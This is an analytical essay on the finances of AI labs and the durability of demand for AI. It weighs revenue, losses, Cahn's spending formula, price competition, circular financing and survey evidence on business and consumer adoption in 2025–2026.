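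OpenAI has grown a great deal since then, but its losses have not shrunk. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $5.7 billion, a little more than Anthropic's (A Letter a Day, 2026). By the third quarter Anthropic's revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), which implies about $10 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI's operating loss that quarter was $13.5 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). On these figures, it spent about $2.35 for every dollar it took in.

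OpenAI's revenue then reportedly stopped growing, at least for a while. Forlini (2026), in the 4 December Fortune article *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and some 20 per cent below the company's plan. The Journal's anonymous sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI had released in November. OpenAI also expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, which Huxiu says is 80 per cent more than the company had forecast at the start of the year.

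Two flat months after a disappointing model are weak evidence about the long run. OpenAI's revenue had grown by about 50 per cent in the previous quarter, ChatGPT has just passed 100 million paying users, and its advertising sales, Huxiu reports, recently rose from $2 billion to $3 billion a year. The $50 billion figure is also uncertain. Forlini notes that a company can extrapolate annualised revenue from as little as one day, and OpenAI would not tell Fortune how it calculates its own. According to Landymore, the figure is partly a forecast, because OpenAI combines income from current subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year.

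Still, the stall matters to the no-winter argument because OpenAI's spending plans assumed rapid growth. Huxiu reports that the company had expected to end the year at $70 billion or more. OpenAI expects to use up another $40 billion of cash in 2027, and it has had trouble raising $20 billion from investors. It needs outside money to continue at its present size, while Anthropic currently does not.

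### Cahn's formula

The labs' accounts leave out most of the industry's spending, because other companies own most of the data centres. In *AI's $200B Question*, published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital in September 2023, Sequoia partner David Cahn introduced a simple way to estimate how much revenue all the data-centre equipment would need to bring in.

The formula starts with Nvidia's annualised revenue from data-centre chips, since Nvidia sells most of the chips on which AI runs. Cahn doubles this number because a chip is only about half the cost of a working data centre. In 2023 he explained the other half as energy, and in his later version, as Tom's Hardware sets it out, it covers buildings and backup generators too. He then doubles the result because whoever buys the computing power has to make a profit from it. Cahn assumes a gross margin of 50 per cent, which means that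 a company paying $1 for computing sells what it makes with it for $2. So

revenue needed = Nvidia's annualised data-centre revenue × 2 × 2.

In 2023 Cahn calculated that Nvidia's sales of $50 billion a year implied a need for $200 billion in AI revenue. He repeated the calculation in 2024, in Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*, when Nvidia's sales were heading for about $150 billion a year. That implied data-centre costs of $300 billion and a need for $600 billion in revenue. OpenAI was then earning about $3 billion a year. TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises a later interview with Cahn, puts the whole industry at roughly a tenth of the way to the target.

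Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue, $115.8 billion, covers all its products, including chips for games and cars. If data centres account for nine-tenths of it, that is $104 billion a quarter, or $417 billion a year. Doubling that gives data-centre costs of $834 billion, and doubling again gives about $1.67 trillion of revenue needed. Cahn's update earlier in 2026 was titled *AI's $1.5T Question*. By the same formula, $1.5 trillion corresponds to Nvidia data-centre sales of about $94 billion a quarter, so Nvidia's growth since then would explain the difference.

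Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October and that OpenAI's was about $50 billion. Together they equal about 8 per cent of the $1.67 trillion target. The industry's full share is higher, because other companies also sell AI. The labs' share has grown since 2024, when OpenAI's $3 billion was only half a per cent of the target at the time. But the shortfall in dollars has also grown, because the target has risen by more than $1 trillion.

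### Testing the formula

The formula's second doubling has held up well. Cahn guessed in 2023 that a healthy AI business would earn about $2 for each dollar it spent on computing, and Anthropic earned $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.72 in the third. The formula is harder to defend when people compare its result with a single year's revenue.

The $1.67 trillion is the revenue needed from one year's purchases over their whole working life. Buteau, who compiled a digest of Cahn's writing, likewise describes the original $200 billion as the revenue required for one year of chip spending. The revenue the industry needs this year therefore depends on how long chips last and how many older ones are still in use.

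Suppose that chips last five years and earn the same amount in each of them. The newest year's purchases then need to earn $334 billion a year. Nvidia's revenue more than doubled over the past year, so suppose also that purchases have doubled every year. The previous year's chips then need to earn half as much, those from the year before a quarter as much, and so on:

334 + 167 + 83 + 42 + 21 ≈ $650 billion a year.

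This is five times the two labs' annualised revenue, rather than thirteen. If chips last only three years, because they wear out or newer ones make them uneconomic, the same method gives about $970 billion.

Spending also comes before revenue. A chip that Nvidia sold last month may still be waiting for a building or a power supply, and Cahn predicted in *AI in 2026* that many data-centre projects would fall behind schedule that year. If equipment takes a year to start earning, today's revenue only has to support what customers had bought by a year ago. With purchases doubling every year, that halves the revenue required again, to about $325 billion if chips last five years.

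These corrections lower the revenue required only while chip purchases are growing. If purchases stay at today's level, after five years every generation of chips in use will be as large as the newest one, and the companies will need the full $1.67 trillion a year. The revenue gap is therefore smaller today than the formula suggests, but the companies have committed themselves to a much larger one unless their sales keep growing very fast. Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of about $17.7 billion in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, their revenue had reached an annual rate of $108 billion, six times as much. Another year of such growth would close most of the gap, but Anthropic's quarterly growth has already fallen from 144 to 47 per cent, and OpenAI's revenue has stopped growing.

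Adding together AI companies' revenues can count the same customer payment more than once. Suppose a law firm pays $100 to a start-up for software, the start-up pays Anthropic $60 for the model behind it, and Anthropic pays Amazon $35 to run the model. The three companies report $195 in revenue, but the law firm paid only $100. Hyperscalers' AI-related cloud revenue can't just be added to the labs' revenue, because a good deal of it comes from the labs. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Microsoft also sells AI to many ordinary businesses, and their payments do add to the industry's total.

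Some of AI's value never appears as AI revenue. Google can use AI to answer searches, and Meta can use it to choose which advertisements people see. Nobody receives a bill for this, but it may bring in more advertising money. Cahn's formula includes the cost of the chips that do this work, while the usual totals of AI revenue leave out what they earn, so the gap looks too large. It is hard to say by how much, because a search company that adds AI to keep its users from moving to ChatGPT may be protecting income it already had. That is a good reason to buy chips, but it doesn't bring new money into the industry.

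The formula also leaves out spending on AI chips that does not appear in Nvidia's sales. Google designs its own AI chips, and Sacra notes that Anthropic has agreed to lease some of them through the chip company Broadcom.

The formula is therefore a poor measure of the gap in any one year, but a reasonable guide to how much growth the industry is counting on. Even the most generous version above, which assumes long-lived chips and a year's delay, requires revenue two and a half times what the two largest labs earn. Other AI sales and extra advertising could conceivably make up the difference today, but they are very unlikely to do so in a few years, given the revenue that the present rate of purchases will require by then.

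### Price wars

Revenue could also keep growing without producing much profit. Gary Marcus, who warned about the limits of deep learning in 2018, has argued this since 2023, when he asked whether generative AI might turn out to be a dud. Its revenue was then tiny compared with the valuations of the companies selling it. In 2024 he predicted that seven to ten companies would soon have models about as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, leading to price wars and modest profits. He again forecast little or no profit from AI models for 2025.

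His prediction is based on price competition. Labs use similar methods, data and chips, so their models end up similar, and customers choose the cheapest. Training a model is expensive, but answering one more question with it costs very little. A lab that is losing customers will therefore cut its price as long as the lower price still covers the cost of answering. If every lab does this, none earns back what it spent on training.

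By 2026 this had become a standard criticism of the labs. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026), a reply to the critics, concedes that they are right about prices. The cost of any given level of ability falls about tenfold a year. A million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3 cost $60 in 2021 and $0.06 in 2024. Sacra adds that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when a new release changes which model is best for a task. It cites the legal software company Spellbook, which moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market.

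Nicolas answers that labs compete to stay ahead, and that a lab can do well even though each of its models soon loses its value. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, finds that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old, which fits this description. Its customers mostly buy the best model available, or one close to it, and pay much more than they would for last year's abilities.

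Falling prices can also increase sales. If the cost of having AI check a contract falls from $10 to $1, a company that checked only its largest contracts may start checking all of them. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst says that Anthropic can increase its revenue despite falling prices if use grows faster than the price per token declines. So far, use has grown faster. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so lower prices reduced its growth by about a tenth, assuming customers would have used just as much at the old prices. They would probably have used less, which would make the true reduction smaller.

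How much Anthropic keeps from each sale was uncertain until it published its accounts. Before then, PitchBook (2026) had estimated a gross margin of about 44 per cent for the second quarter. That would put the cost of sales at about $6.5 billion, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in the quarter, including training. Herrera and Kahn report that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.3 billion, which leaves a margin of about 85 per cent. Palazzolo gives the same figure in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

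A margin of 85 per cent suggests that competition has not driven prices down to the cost of answering questions. But Marcus's prediction was about profits, and training uses up most of the margin. Over the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, and OpenAI lost far more. Marcus was right about the number of competing models and the price cuts, and so far about the thin profits. He was wrong if he thought this would keep the labs small. But if the labs must keep training new models to keep their customers, training is less optional than it appears in the accounts, and high margins on each sale may never lead to high profits.

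### Circular financing

Some of the industry's revenue is money that its companies first invested in their customers. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest another $5 billion in Anthropic immediately, and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones. That same month Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, according to the site anintent, which cites Fortune.

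Amazon records this money as an investment rather than a cost. Anthropic can use it to rent Amazon's computers, and Amazon records the rent as revenue. Up to $25 billion of Amazon's future cloud revenue could therefore be money that Amazon itself supplied. A reader who saw only the revenue might conclude that outside customers wanted that much more AI.

The investment can also look better because of the growth it funded. When other investors later bought Anthropic shares at a higher price, Amazon raised the recorded value of its own shares. *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes Amazon's report for the second quarter of 2026, which records an increase of about $50.5 billion. This gain did not come from customers' payments, and a fall in Anthropic's share price could reverse it.

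The deal is not improper, and Amazon does provide the computers. Whether it is dangerous depends on how much of the rent Anthropic's customers can cover. Even if Amazon pays the full $25 billion, at least three-quarters of the $100 billion commitment must come from somewhere else. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, so its customers are currently covering the rent.

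OpenAI's position in 2025 was much closer to what critics fear. It paid Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, about $17 billion, which was more than the $13.07 billion it received from all its customers. It therefore could not have paid Microsoft without investors' money. If investors had refused, Microsoft would have lost revenue even if OpenAI had kept all its customers.

The same thing can happen on a smaller scale among the labs' customers. Some of them are start-ups that buy tokens with venture capital, so part of the labs' revenue would disappear if investors stopped funding the start-ups. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though their share fell to 21 per cent in the third quarter. These figures don't measure how much of the revenue ultimately came from investors.

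### How far spending would fall

One way to estimate the lowest level AI spending could fall to is to suppose that all outside finance stopped tomorrow. The estimate for Anthropic assumes that sales stay at their level in the third quarter of 2026, and that the company doesn't touch its savings, keeps its staff and other overheads, and drops the donation scheme. It also assumes that serving customers costs 15 per cent of revenue, as it did in the first half of the year.

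Anthropic's costs in the quarter were $17.5 billion. Taking away $9.9 billion for computing and $2.0 billion for donations leaves about $5.7 billion for everything else. Out of revenue of $17.0 billion, that leaves

17.0 − 5.7 = $11.3 billion for computing.

Serving customers would take about $2.5 billion of this, leaving $8.8 billion a quarter, or about $35 billion a year, for training and research. That is slightly more than Anthropic spends on them now. If the accounts record free use or some other expense elsewhere, and serving customers really costs twice as much, about $25 billion a year would be left.

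The calculation for OpenAI is much rougher because the company hasn't published a similar breakdown. Its third-quarter costs were about $23.5 billion and its revenue was about $10 billion, so it would have to cut costs by more than half to cover them with revenue. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week but only about a tenth of them pay, so OpenAI must spend a lot on serving people who bring in no subscription money. It would have $10 billion a year for training if serving users, staff and other overheads took three-quarters of its revenue, and nothing if they took all of it.

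On these assumptions, present revenue could pay for between $25 billion and $45 billion a year of training and research at the two labs. Even the lower figure is, before adjusting for inflation, about 25 times what companies invested in AI in 1985.

Data centres have much less protection. If the two labs paid all their revenue, about $108 billion a year, to data-centre owners, it would cover only an eighth of the $834 billion that Cahn's method gives for current spending. Nearly all the rest would have to come from other AI customers, the hyperscalers' profits on search, shopping and ordinary cloud services, or lenders.

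The labs' savings would delay any cuts. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion for computing and infrastructure in the year from October 2026, but by the calculation above it would have only about $45 billion a year for computing. It could easily cover the difference from the $132 billion it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, even without the money from its share sale. Its bills then rise to an average of about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, so it needs its revenue to grow. Forlini cites a source who says OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is available to spend, it would last almost three years at the 2026 rate.

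After that, the two labs would have to cover their costs from customers' payments. In the third quarter, their combined costs were about $41 billion and their combined revenue about $27 billion, so if revenue held steady, they would have to cut spending by a third. If a crisis also reduced revenue by a quarter, they would have to cut spending by half. Such a fall is quite possible, because many customers can leave without notice and some depend on venture capital themselves.

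Revenue on this scale makes it very hard to imagine spending falling to almost nothing, because some labs could keep training models without new investors. But spending could still fall by half, even at the labs themselves, and data centre construction could fall much further.

The cuts could also reduce revenue. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than about six months old, so a lab that stopped training while its rivals continued would probably lose customers within a year. If every lab slowed down together, customers would have no newer model to switch to, and the labs could keep earning revenue from their existing models for much longer. A shortage of money across the industry might therefore hurt a lab's sales less than a shortage that affected that lab alone.

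## Use: whether broad adoption makes demand durable

Few people used expert systems, so hardly anyone outside the industry noticed when companies gave them up in the late 1980s. More than a billion people now use ChatGPT every week. Optimists conclude that the world can't abandon AI as it abandoned expert systems, and that demand would survive a disappointment that scared off investors.

People come to depend on their tools. Someone who drafts every letter with a chatbot gets out of the habit of writing without one, and a company that reorganises its customer service around AI may no longer employ enough people to do the work without it. Giving up AI is then harder than keeping it. AI's users also live in many countries and do many different jobs, so a failure in one use, such as medical advice, need not put people off the others.

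To prevent a winter, though, users also have to pay enough that companies go on investing in new systems.

### ChatGPT's billion users

Adam Fry, who runs consumer products at OpenAI, said on 2 November 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. According to Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), that was 200 million more than two months earlier.

This is a weekly figure, so it doesn't show how many people use ChatGPT every day. In its published research, OpenAI counts people as active if they have sent a message in the previous seven days. If Fry used the same definition, the 1.2 billion includes people who work with ChatGPT all day and people who asked it for one recipe. Someone with separate accounts for home and work may also count twice.

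Figures on how often people use ChatGPT are older. In mid-2025 it had about 700 million weekly users and handled about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to PPC Land. That is about 3.6 messages a day per weekly user, though a minority of heavy users may well send most of them. Over the year to June 2025, the share of consumers' messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to over 70 per cent. Personal use doesn't depend on corporate budgets, so it is harder to cut in a recession, but it also tends to bring in less money.

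OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) is the closest thing to public evidence on whether people stay. Six months after signing up, users sent 50 per cent more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI sampled one in a thousand accounts opened between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026 and followed them to the end of May, so only people who joined in roughly the first six weeks could have reached the six-month mark.

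The average can also rise while many people leave. Suppose 100 new users each send one message a day. If half of them stop and the other half start sending three, the average over the original 100 rises by 50 per cent, to 1.5. OpenAI did not publish the share of new users who were still active after six months, which would be a much better measure of durability.

### Free use and paid use

At a press briefing on 2 December 2026, OpenAI said it had more than 100 million paying subscribers, or about one in twelve weekly users. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, warns against comparing this directly with the 50 million that OpenAI announced in February, because the earlier figure excluded business plans. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports that OpenAI also had more than 9 million paying business users in February.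 If the two groups didn't overlap, OpenAI had about 59 million paying users in February, and the number has since grown by about 70 per cent.

Weekly users grew by only a third over the same nine months, so the share who pay rose from between 6 and 7 per cent to about 8 per cent. This is good evidence for the optimists, because those who pay could use ChatGPT for free. It is less clear how many pay with their own money, because OpenAI has not disclosed how many of the 100 million are individual subscribers and how many are on business plans.

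The other 1.1 billion users pay nothing. OpenAI's advertising sales of about $3 billion a year come to less than $3 for each of them, so their use depends on OpenAI covering the rest of the cost. If money became scarce, OpenAI could limit free use, show more advertisements or try to charge. Many people would then probably move to whichever rival was still free.

A price rise would also test demand from paying users. Suppose that 100 people each pay a lab $20 a month and cost it $25 a month to serve, so the lab loses $500 a month. If it doubles the price and 60 of them leave, it makes a profit of $600 a month from the remaining 40. The lab is then a sounder business and would probably survive a winter. But its revenue has fallen and it needs 60 per cent less computing power, so it has no reason to order more chips.

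However, prices might not have to rise. Existing models keep getting cheaper to run, so a lab that stopped improving its free model could soon run it for very little money, and most of today's use could continue through a winter.

### How many businesses use AI

Businesses can pay far more than individuals, so critics focus on them. The best official measure of business AI use in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, rotating through a panel of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). One question is whether the business has used AI in the previous two weeks.

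In September 2023, 3.7 per cent of businesses told the US Census Bureau that they used AI "in producing goods or services", and by late 2025 about 10 per cent did, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. In November 2025 the Bureau began to ask about AI in any business function, including tasks such as drafting emails, and the figure jumped to about 18 per cent, mostly because of the new wording. On the new question, use rose from 17.3 per cent in early November 2025 to 24.6 per cent around the end of September 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

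Businesses have adopted AI at least as fast as they planned. At the beginning of 2025, about 9 per cent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that actual use was in line with this by the end of June. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 per cent expected to be using it within six months. By the autumn, slightly more than that were using it. If businesses were trying AI and giving it up in large numbers, adoption would probably have fallen short of their plans.

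One false alarm came in September 2025, when the asset manager Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census figures titled *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*. Use among companies with at least 250 employees had fallen from about 14 to 12 per cent. Willison charted newer data and found that, on the broader question, use among these companies rose from around 30 per cent in February 2026 to 40.7 per cent in October. The next figures may be harder to interpret because, to comply with an executive order, the Bureau has since 19 October asked businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)".

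Other measures give much higher numbers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, based on data from Ramp, which supplies corporate payment cards and can see what its customers buy. Although Ramp's figure leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, it is twice the Census figure, presumably because Ramp's customers are unusually keen on new technology. The Ramp data also show OpenAI's share of businesses levelling off after most of 2025 while Anthropic's rose sharply, so businesses seem more attached to AI than to any one supplier.

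Most businesses that use AI don't yet use it for much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, finds that 57 per cent of the firms using AI did so in at most three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds of users relied on it only to help people with tasks, not to take any over. A company can cancel a tool like that without much disruption, but it may have little reason to because the tool is cheap.

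### The 95 per cent figure

The most famous statistic cited against business AI is that 95 per cent of corporate pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by Project NANDA, which grew out of MIT. Between January and June 2025 the researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

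The figure refers to AI tools that a company builds or buys for a specific task. Sixty per cent of organisations had looked into such tools, 20 per cent had run a pilot and 5 per cent had successfully implemented one. The "95 per cent" therefore counts every organisation that had not implemented a tool, including the 40 per cent that had never looked into them and the 40 per cent that had looked but not run a pilot. Among organisations that ran a pilot, the failure rate was 75 per cent, which is still bad but lower than 95 per cent.

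General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT did far better. Half of the organisations had piloted them and 40 per cent had implemented them, a success rate of 80 per cent.

The report defines success in two ways. Under the chart with the 5 per cent figure, a tool succeeds if users or executives have remarked that it caused "a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L [profit and loss] impact". In the appendix, success means getting beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets, and the researchers assessed financial returns six months after the pilot. Neither definition supports the summary's claim that 95 per cent of organisations are getting "zero return". Under the first definition, a tool that saved its users some time would count as a failure if no interviewee called the improvement marked.

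The researchers also report that about 67 per cent of tools developed with outside partners were deployed, compared with about 33 per cent of those built in-house. If both figures are right, at least a third of these projects were deployed. The figures may be higher than the 5 per cent because they use a looser standard, but most people who quote the 95 per cent are probably unaware of them.

The sample is also small. If the percentages describe the 52 organisations in the interviews, 5 per cent is two or three of them. The researchers call the figures "directionally accurate" and warn that six months may be too short to judge complex systems. Large companies took nine months or more to get from a pilot to full use. Project NANDA also has a stake in its explanation for the failures. It mainly blames tools that can't remember or learn from feedback, and it develops infrastructure for AI agents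 that are supposed to do both.

It still seems plausible that in early 2025 employees liked ChatGPT and many expensive corporate tools were worse. A corporate lawyer whose firm had paid $50,000 for a contract-analysis tool told the researchers that she kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting. Her firm had real demand for AI, but that demand was worth perhaps $20 a month.

### What chief executives report

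The accounting and consulting firm PwC (2026) has much better data. For its 29th Global CEO Survey, it questioned 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries between 30 September and 10 November 2025, and weighted the answers by the size of each country's economy. It asked how AI had affected their companies' revenue and costs over the previous 12 months. Thirty per cent reported higher revenue and 26 per cent reported lower costs. Twelve per cent reported both, and 56 per cent reported neither.

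In PwC's survey, 44 per cent of chief executives thought AI had already raised revenue or cut costs, though the headlines were about the 56 per cent who did not. This doesn't establish that AI paid for itself, because PwC did not ask how large the gains were. A company that spent $10 million on AI to save $1 million elsewhere could report a benefit. Twenty-two per cent said AI had increased their costs. The answers are also impressions, and a chief executive who has told shareholders about an AI strategy may not be an impartial judge of it.

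PwC surveyed 351 of the same people again in May and June 2026 for *CEO confidence holds as AI gains shift* (2026). The overall results had changed little, with 31 per cent reporting higher revenue, lower costs or both. But about half of the companies had moved between a positive effect, no effect and a negative effect in eight months. Some of this movement must be noise, since AI's effect on a company's revenue is hard to separate from other influences. If the movement is real, though, many companies' gains are not yet secure, and a finance director who can no longer find last year's benefit has a good reason to cut the AI budget.

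Executives at smaller firms are, if anything, less impressed. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine per cent of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity over the past three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, though average use was only an hour and a half a week.

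### Profit margins outside technology

Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, concludes that AI has delivered no financial payoff outside the technology sector. His October 2026 note, which Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes at length, covers the "S&P 493", the large American companies in the S&P 500 share index other than Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. A payoff would appear as rising profit margins or revenue per worker, and Slok finds both flat.

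Slok (2026) argued in a June note that the value of AI companies "rests entirely on the promise" that margins in the S&P 493 will eventually rise. Customers who make no money from AI will sooner or later stop increasing their spending on it. This is probably the critics' best point about business use, because it would hold even if every user loved the product.

But profit margins are a poor way to detect a benefit of the size anyone should expect by now. Slok's August note, *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (2026), reports that margins in health care have halved since 2015. Whatever caused that began long before ChatGPT, and it could easily hide a gain of half a percentage point from AI. Competition can hide gains too. If AI saves every insurer $10 on each policy and they all cut their prices by $10 to attract customers, policyholders receive the whole benefit and the insurers'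 profits don't change. But no insurer could afford to give up AI, because its costs would then be higher than its competitors'.

AI may still be useful to these companies, but Slok's evidence shows that they aren't yet earning visibly more from it, so they have no large new income to pay higher AI bills.

### Whether the gains are coming

The most common reply is that new technologies take time to raise productivity. Slok himself acknowledged in February that AI might follow a J-curve (Fortune, 2026). In this pattern, a company's productivity stays flat or falls while it spends money on software, training and reorganisation, and rises later. In the 1980s the economist Robert Solow joked that you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

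The comparison is less reassuring for investors than for economists. If AI also takes a decade to produce gains, the chips that companies are buying today will wear out or become obsolete well before then. Those companies need customers to pay within about five years.

The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed do expect AI to raise productivity at their firms within three years, by 1.4 per cent on average. The world economy produces roughly $115 trillion a year, so if firms everywhere gained that much, the benefit would be about $1.6 trillion a year. By Cahn's formula, that is slightly less than the industry would eventually need each year if chip purchases stayed at today's level. Businesses would have to pay AI suppliers the entire gain, which they obviously won't do. Consumers will pay for some of the rest, and the executives may be underestimating AI, as most people have. But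 the present rate of spending makes sense only if AI is considerably more useful than these customers expect.

Some studies do find positive returns. *The GenAI Divide* itself describes companies that saved between $2 million and $10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts for customer service and document processing. The Census paper finds that broader use of AI correlates with better commercial performance. But successful firms also have more money to spend on experiments, so it is hard to know how much of the better performance comes from AI.

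Savings on staff would be the most obvious way to pay a large AI bill, but so far they are rare. According to Tabarrok, in a Census Bureau survey in the winter of 2025–26, 2.0 per cent of businesses said AI had decreased their total employment over six months, 2.3 per cent said it had increased it, and the rest reported no change.

### Staff who use AI without permission

Company surveys may also miss much of the use. Challapally and colleagues found that 40 per cent of companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, while employees at more than 90 per cent of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work. If these employees finish their work sooner without telling anyone, the benefit never appears in the company's accounts.

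American data support this, though less strongly than they first appear to. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 18 per cent of firms used AI at the end of 2025, while about 41 per cent of individuals in a separate survey used generative AI for work. Much of the gap arises because large firms use AI more and employ more people. When the Census researchers weighted firms by number of employees, the share using AI rose from 18 to 32 per cent.

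Firms also reported whether their workers used AI in their tasks, and those that said yes employed 41 per cent of workers. For this to agree with the survey of individuals, everyone at those firms would have to use AI, and nobody at any other firm. This is very unlikely, so either the individuals overstated their use or many managers don't know that their staff use AI. Probably both are true to some extent.

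Unsanctioned use is good evidence that people want AI, since they use it without encouragement and sometimes against the rules. Such use would be hard to stop in a downturn, but it earns the labs a small subscription fee at best, and often nothing.

### Experiments with programmers

Surveys can't settle whether AI makes people more productive, because people judge their own speed badly. The research group METR showed this in a randomised experiment in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on open-source software that they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards estimated that it had made them 20 per cent faster.

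Critics quoted this result widely, but it soon went out of date. In February 2026 METR published early results from a second experiment, begun in August 2025. Programmers from the original group now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thought the estimates probably understated the benefit, because some programmers had declined to take part or had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

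That reluctance spoiled the experiment, but it is strong evidence that demand is durable. Programmers who avoid paid work because they might have to do it unaided would presumably resist an employer who tried to take AI away. Programming suits AI unusually well, however, because programmers can run the code to see whether it works. The models have also improved greatly since these experiments, so the effect is probably larger now.

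### Budgets and renewals

If businesses are losing patience with AI, their budgets should show it before surveys of use do, because a company can halve its AI spending and still tell the Census Bureau that it uses AI.

Slok believes this has begun. He wrote in October that mainstream corporate America "is pulling back" and has started to treat spending on tokens as a cost that eats into margins. He contrasts these companies with start-ups, which keep spending more of their investors' money. The rising Census figures are consistent with his view, because they measure how many businesses use AI, not how much they spend.

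In June 2026 Bloomberg (2026) reported that Uber had limited its employees' use of some AI tools after exhausting its AI budget early in the year, and that Walmart had restricted the use of an in-house agent that helped staff with spreadsheets and presentations. Neither company abandoned AI, and demand among Uber's staff was strong enough to exceed what the company had planned to buy. But the limits show that Uber did not think the extra use was worth the extra cost, or at least wasn't sure. When customers increase their use of AI before reviewing their spending, a lab's sales figures make demand look more durable than it is.

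Renewals would be more informative than anecdotes like these. Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900 per cent, but this measure adds all customers' spending together, so it can be high even if most customers leave. If ten customers spent $1 million each last year, and this year nine leave and the tenth spends $90 million, net revenue retention is still 900 per cent. Anthropic has surely lost a much smaller share of its customers, but investors can't tell from this figure whether it has a thousand satisfied customers or a few enormous ones. They would learn much more from the share of customers who renew, and the share who renew for at least as much as before.

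### How investment can fall while use grows

An AI winter could come even if hardly anyone stops using AI. The internet is a precedent. In the five years after the crash of 2000, the number of people online grew from roughly 400 million to about a billion, but American venture capital investment fell by about four-fifths in the first three. Telephone companies had laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, so they could carry the growing traffic for years without laying much more.

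Investment is so volatile because it depends mostly on how fast use is growing, and only partly on how much use there is. Suppose that the world needs 100 data centres to run its AI, and that each lasts five years, so companies replace 20 a year. If use grows by 50 per cent in a year, they need another 50, and build 70 in total. The next year they have 150, of which 30 need replacing. What they build then depends on growth:

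| Growth in use | Extra data centres | Replacements | Total built | Change from year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 75 | 30 | 105 | +50 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 15 | 30 | 45 | −36 per cent |
| None | 0 | 30 | 30 | −57 per cent |

In the last row, construction has fallen by more than half even though nobody has stopped using AI. The example overstates replacement demand, because most real data centres are new and few will need replacing soon. Newer chips also do more work for the same money, so companies could spend even less and still serve everyone.

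Optimists can fairly reply that use still has much room to grow. In the autumn, three-quarters of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they hadn't used AI in the previous two weeks. Existing users could also use AI more. In December 2026 OpenAI released Dots, an always-on agent, to paying users worldwide, and it presumably needs far more computing power than a chatbot that waits for questions. If agents like this become as common as chatbots, use could keep growing rapidly for years after the number of users levels off.

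Growth in use still has to lead to growth in payments. If people send twice as many messages and the price of each falls by 90 per cent, total payments fall by 80 per cent. So far use has grown faster than prices have fallen, but this could easily reverse if most people found last year's model good enough. Slok thinks mainstream companies already feel that way.

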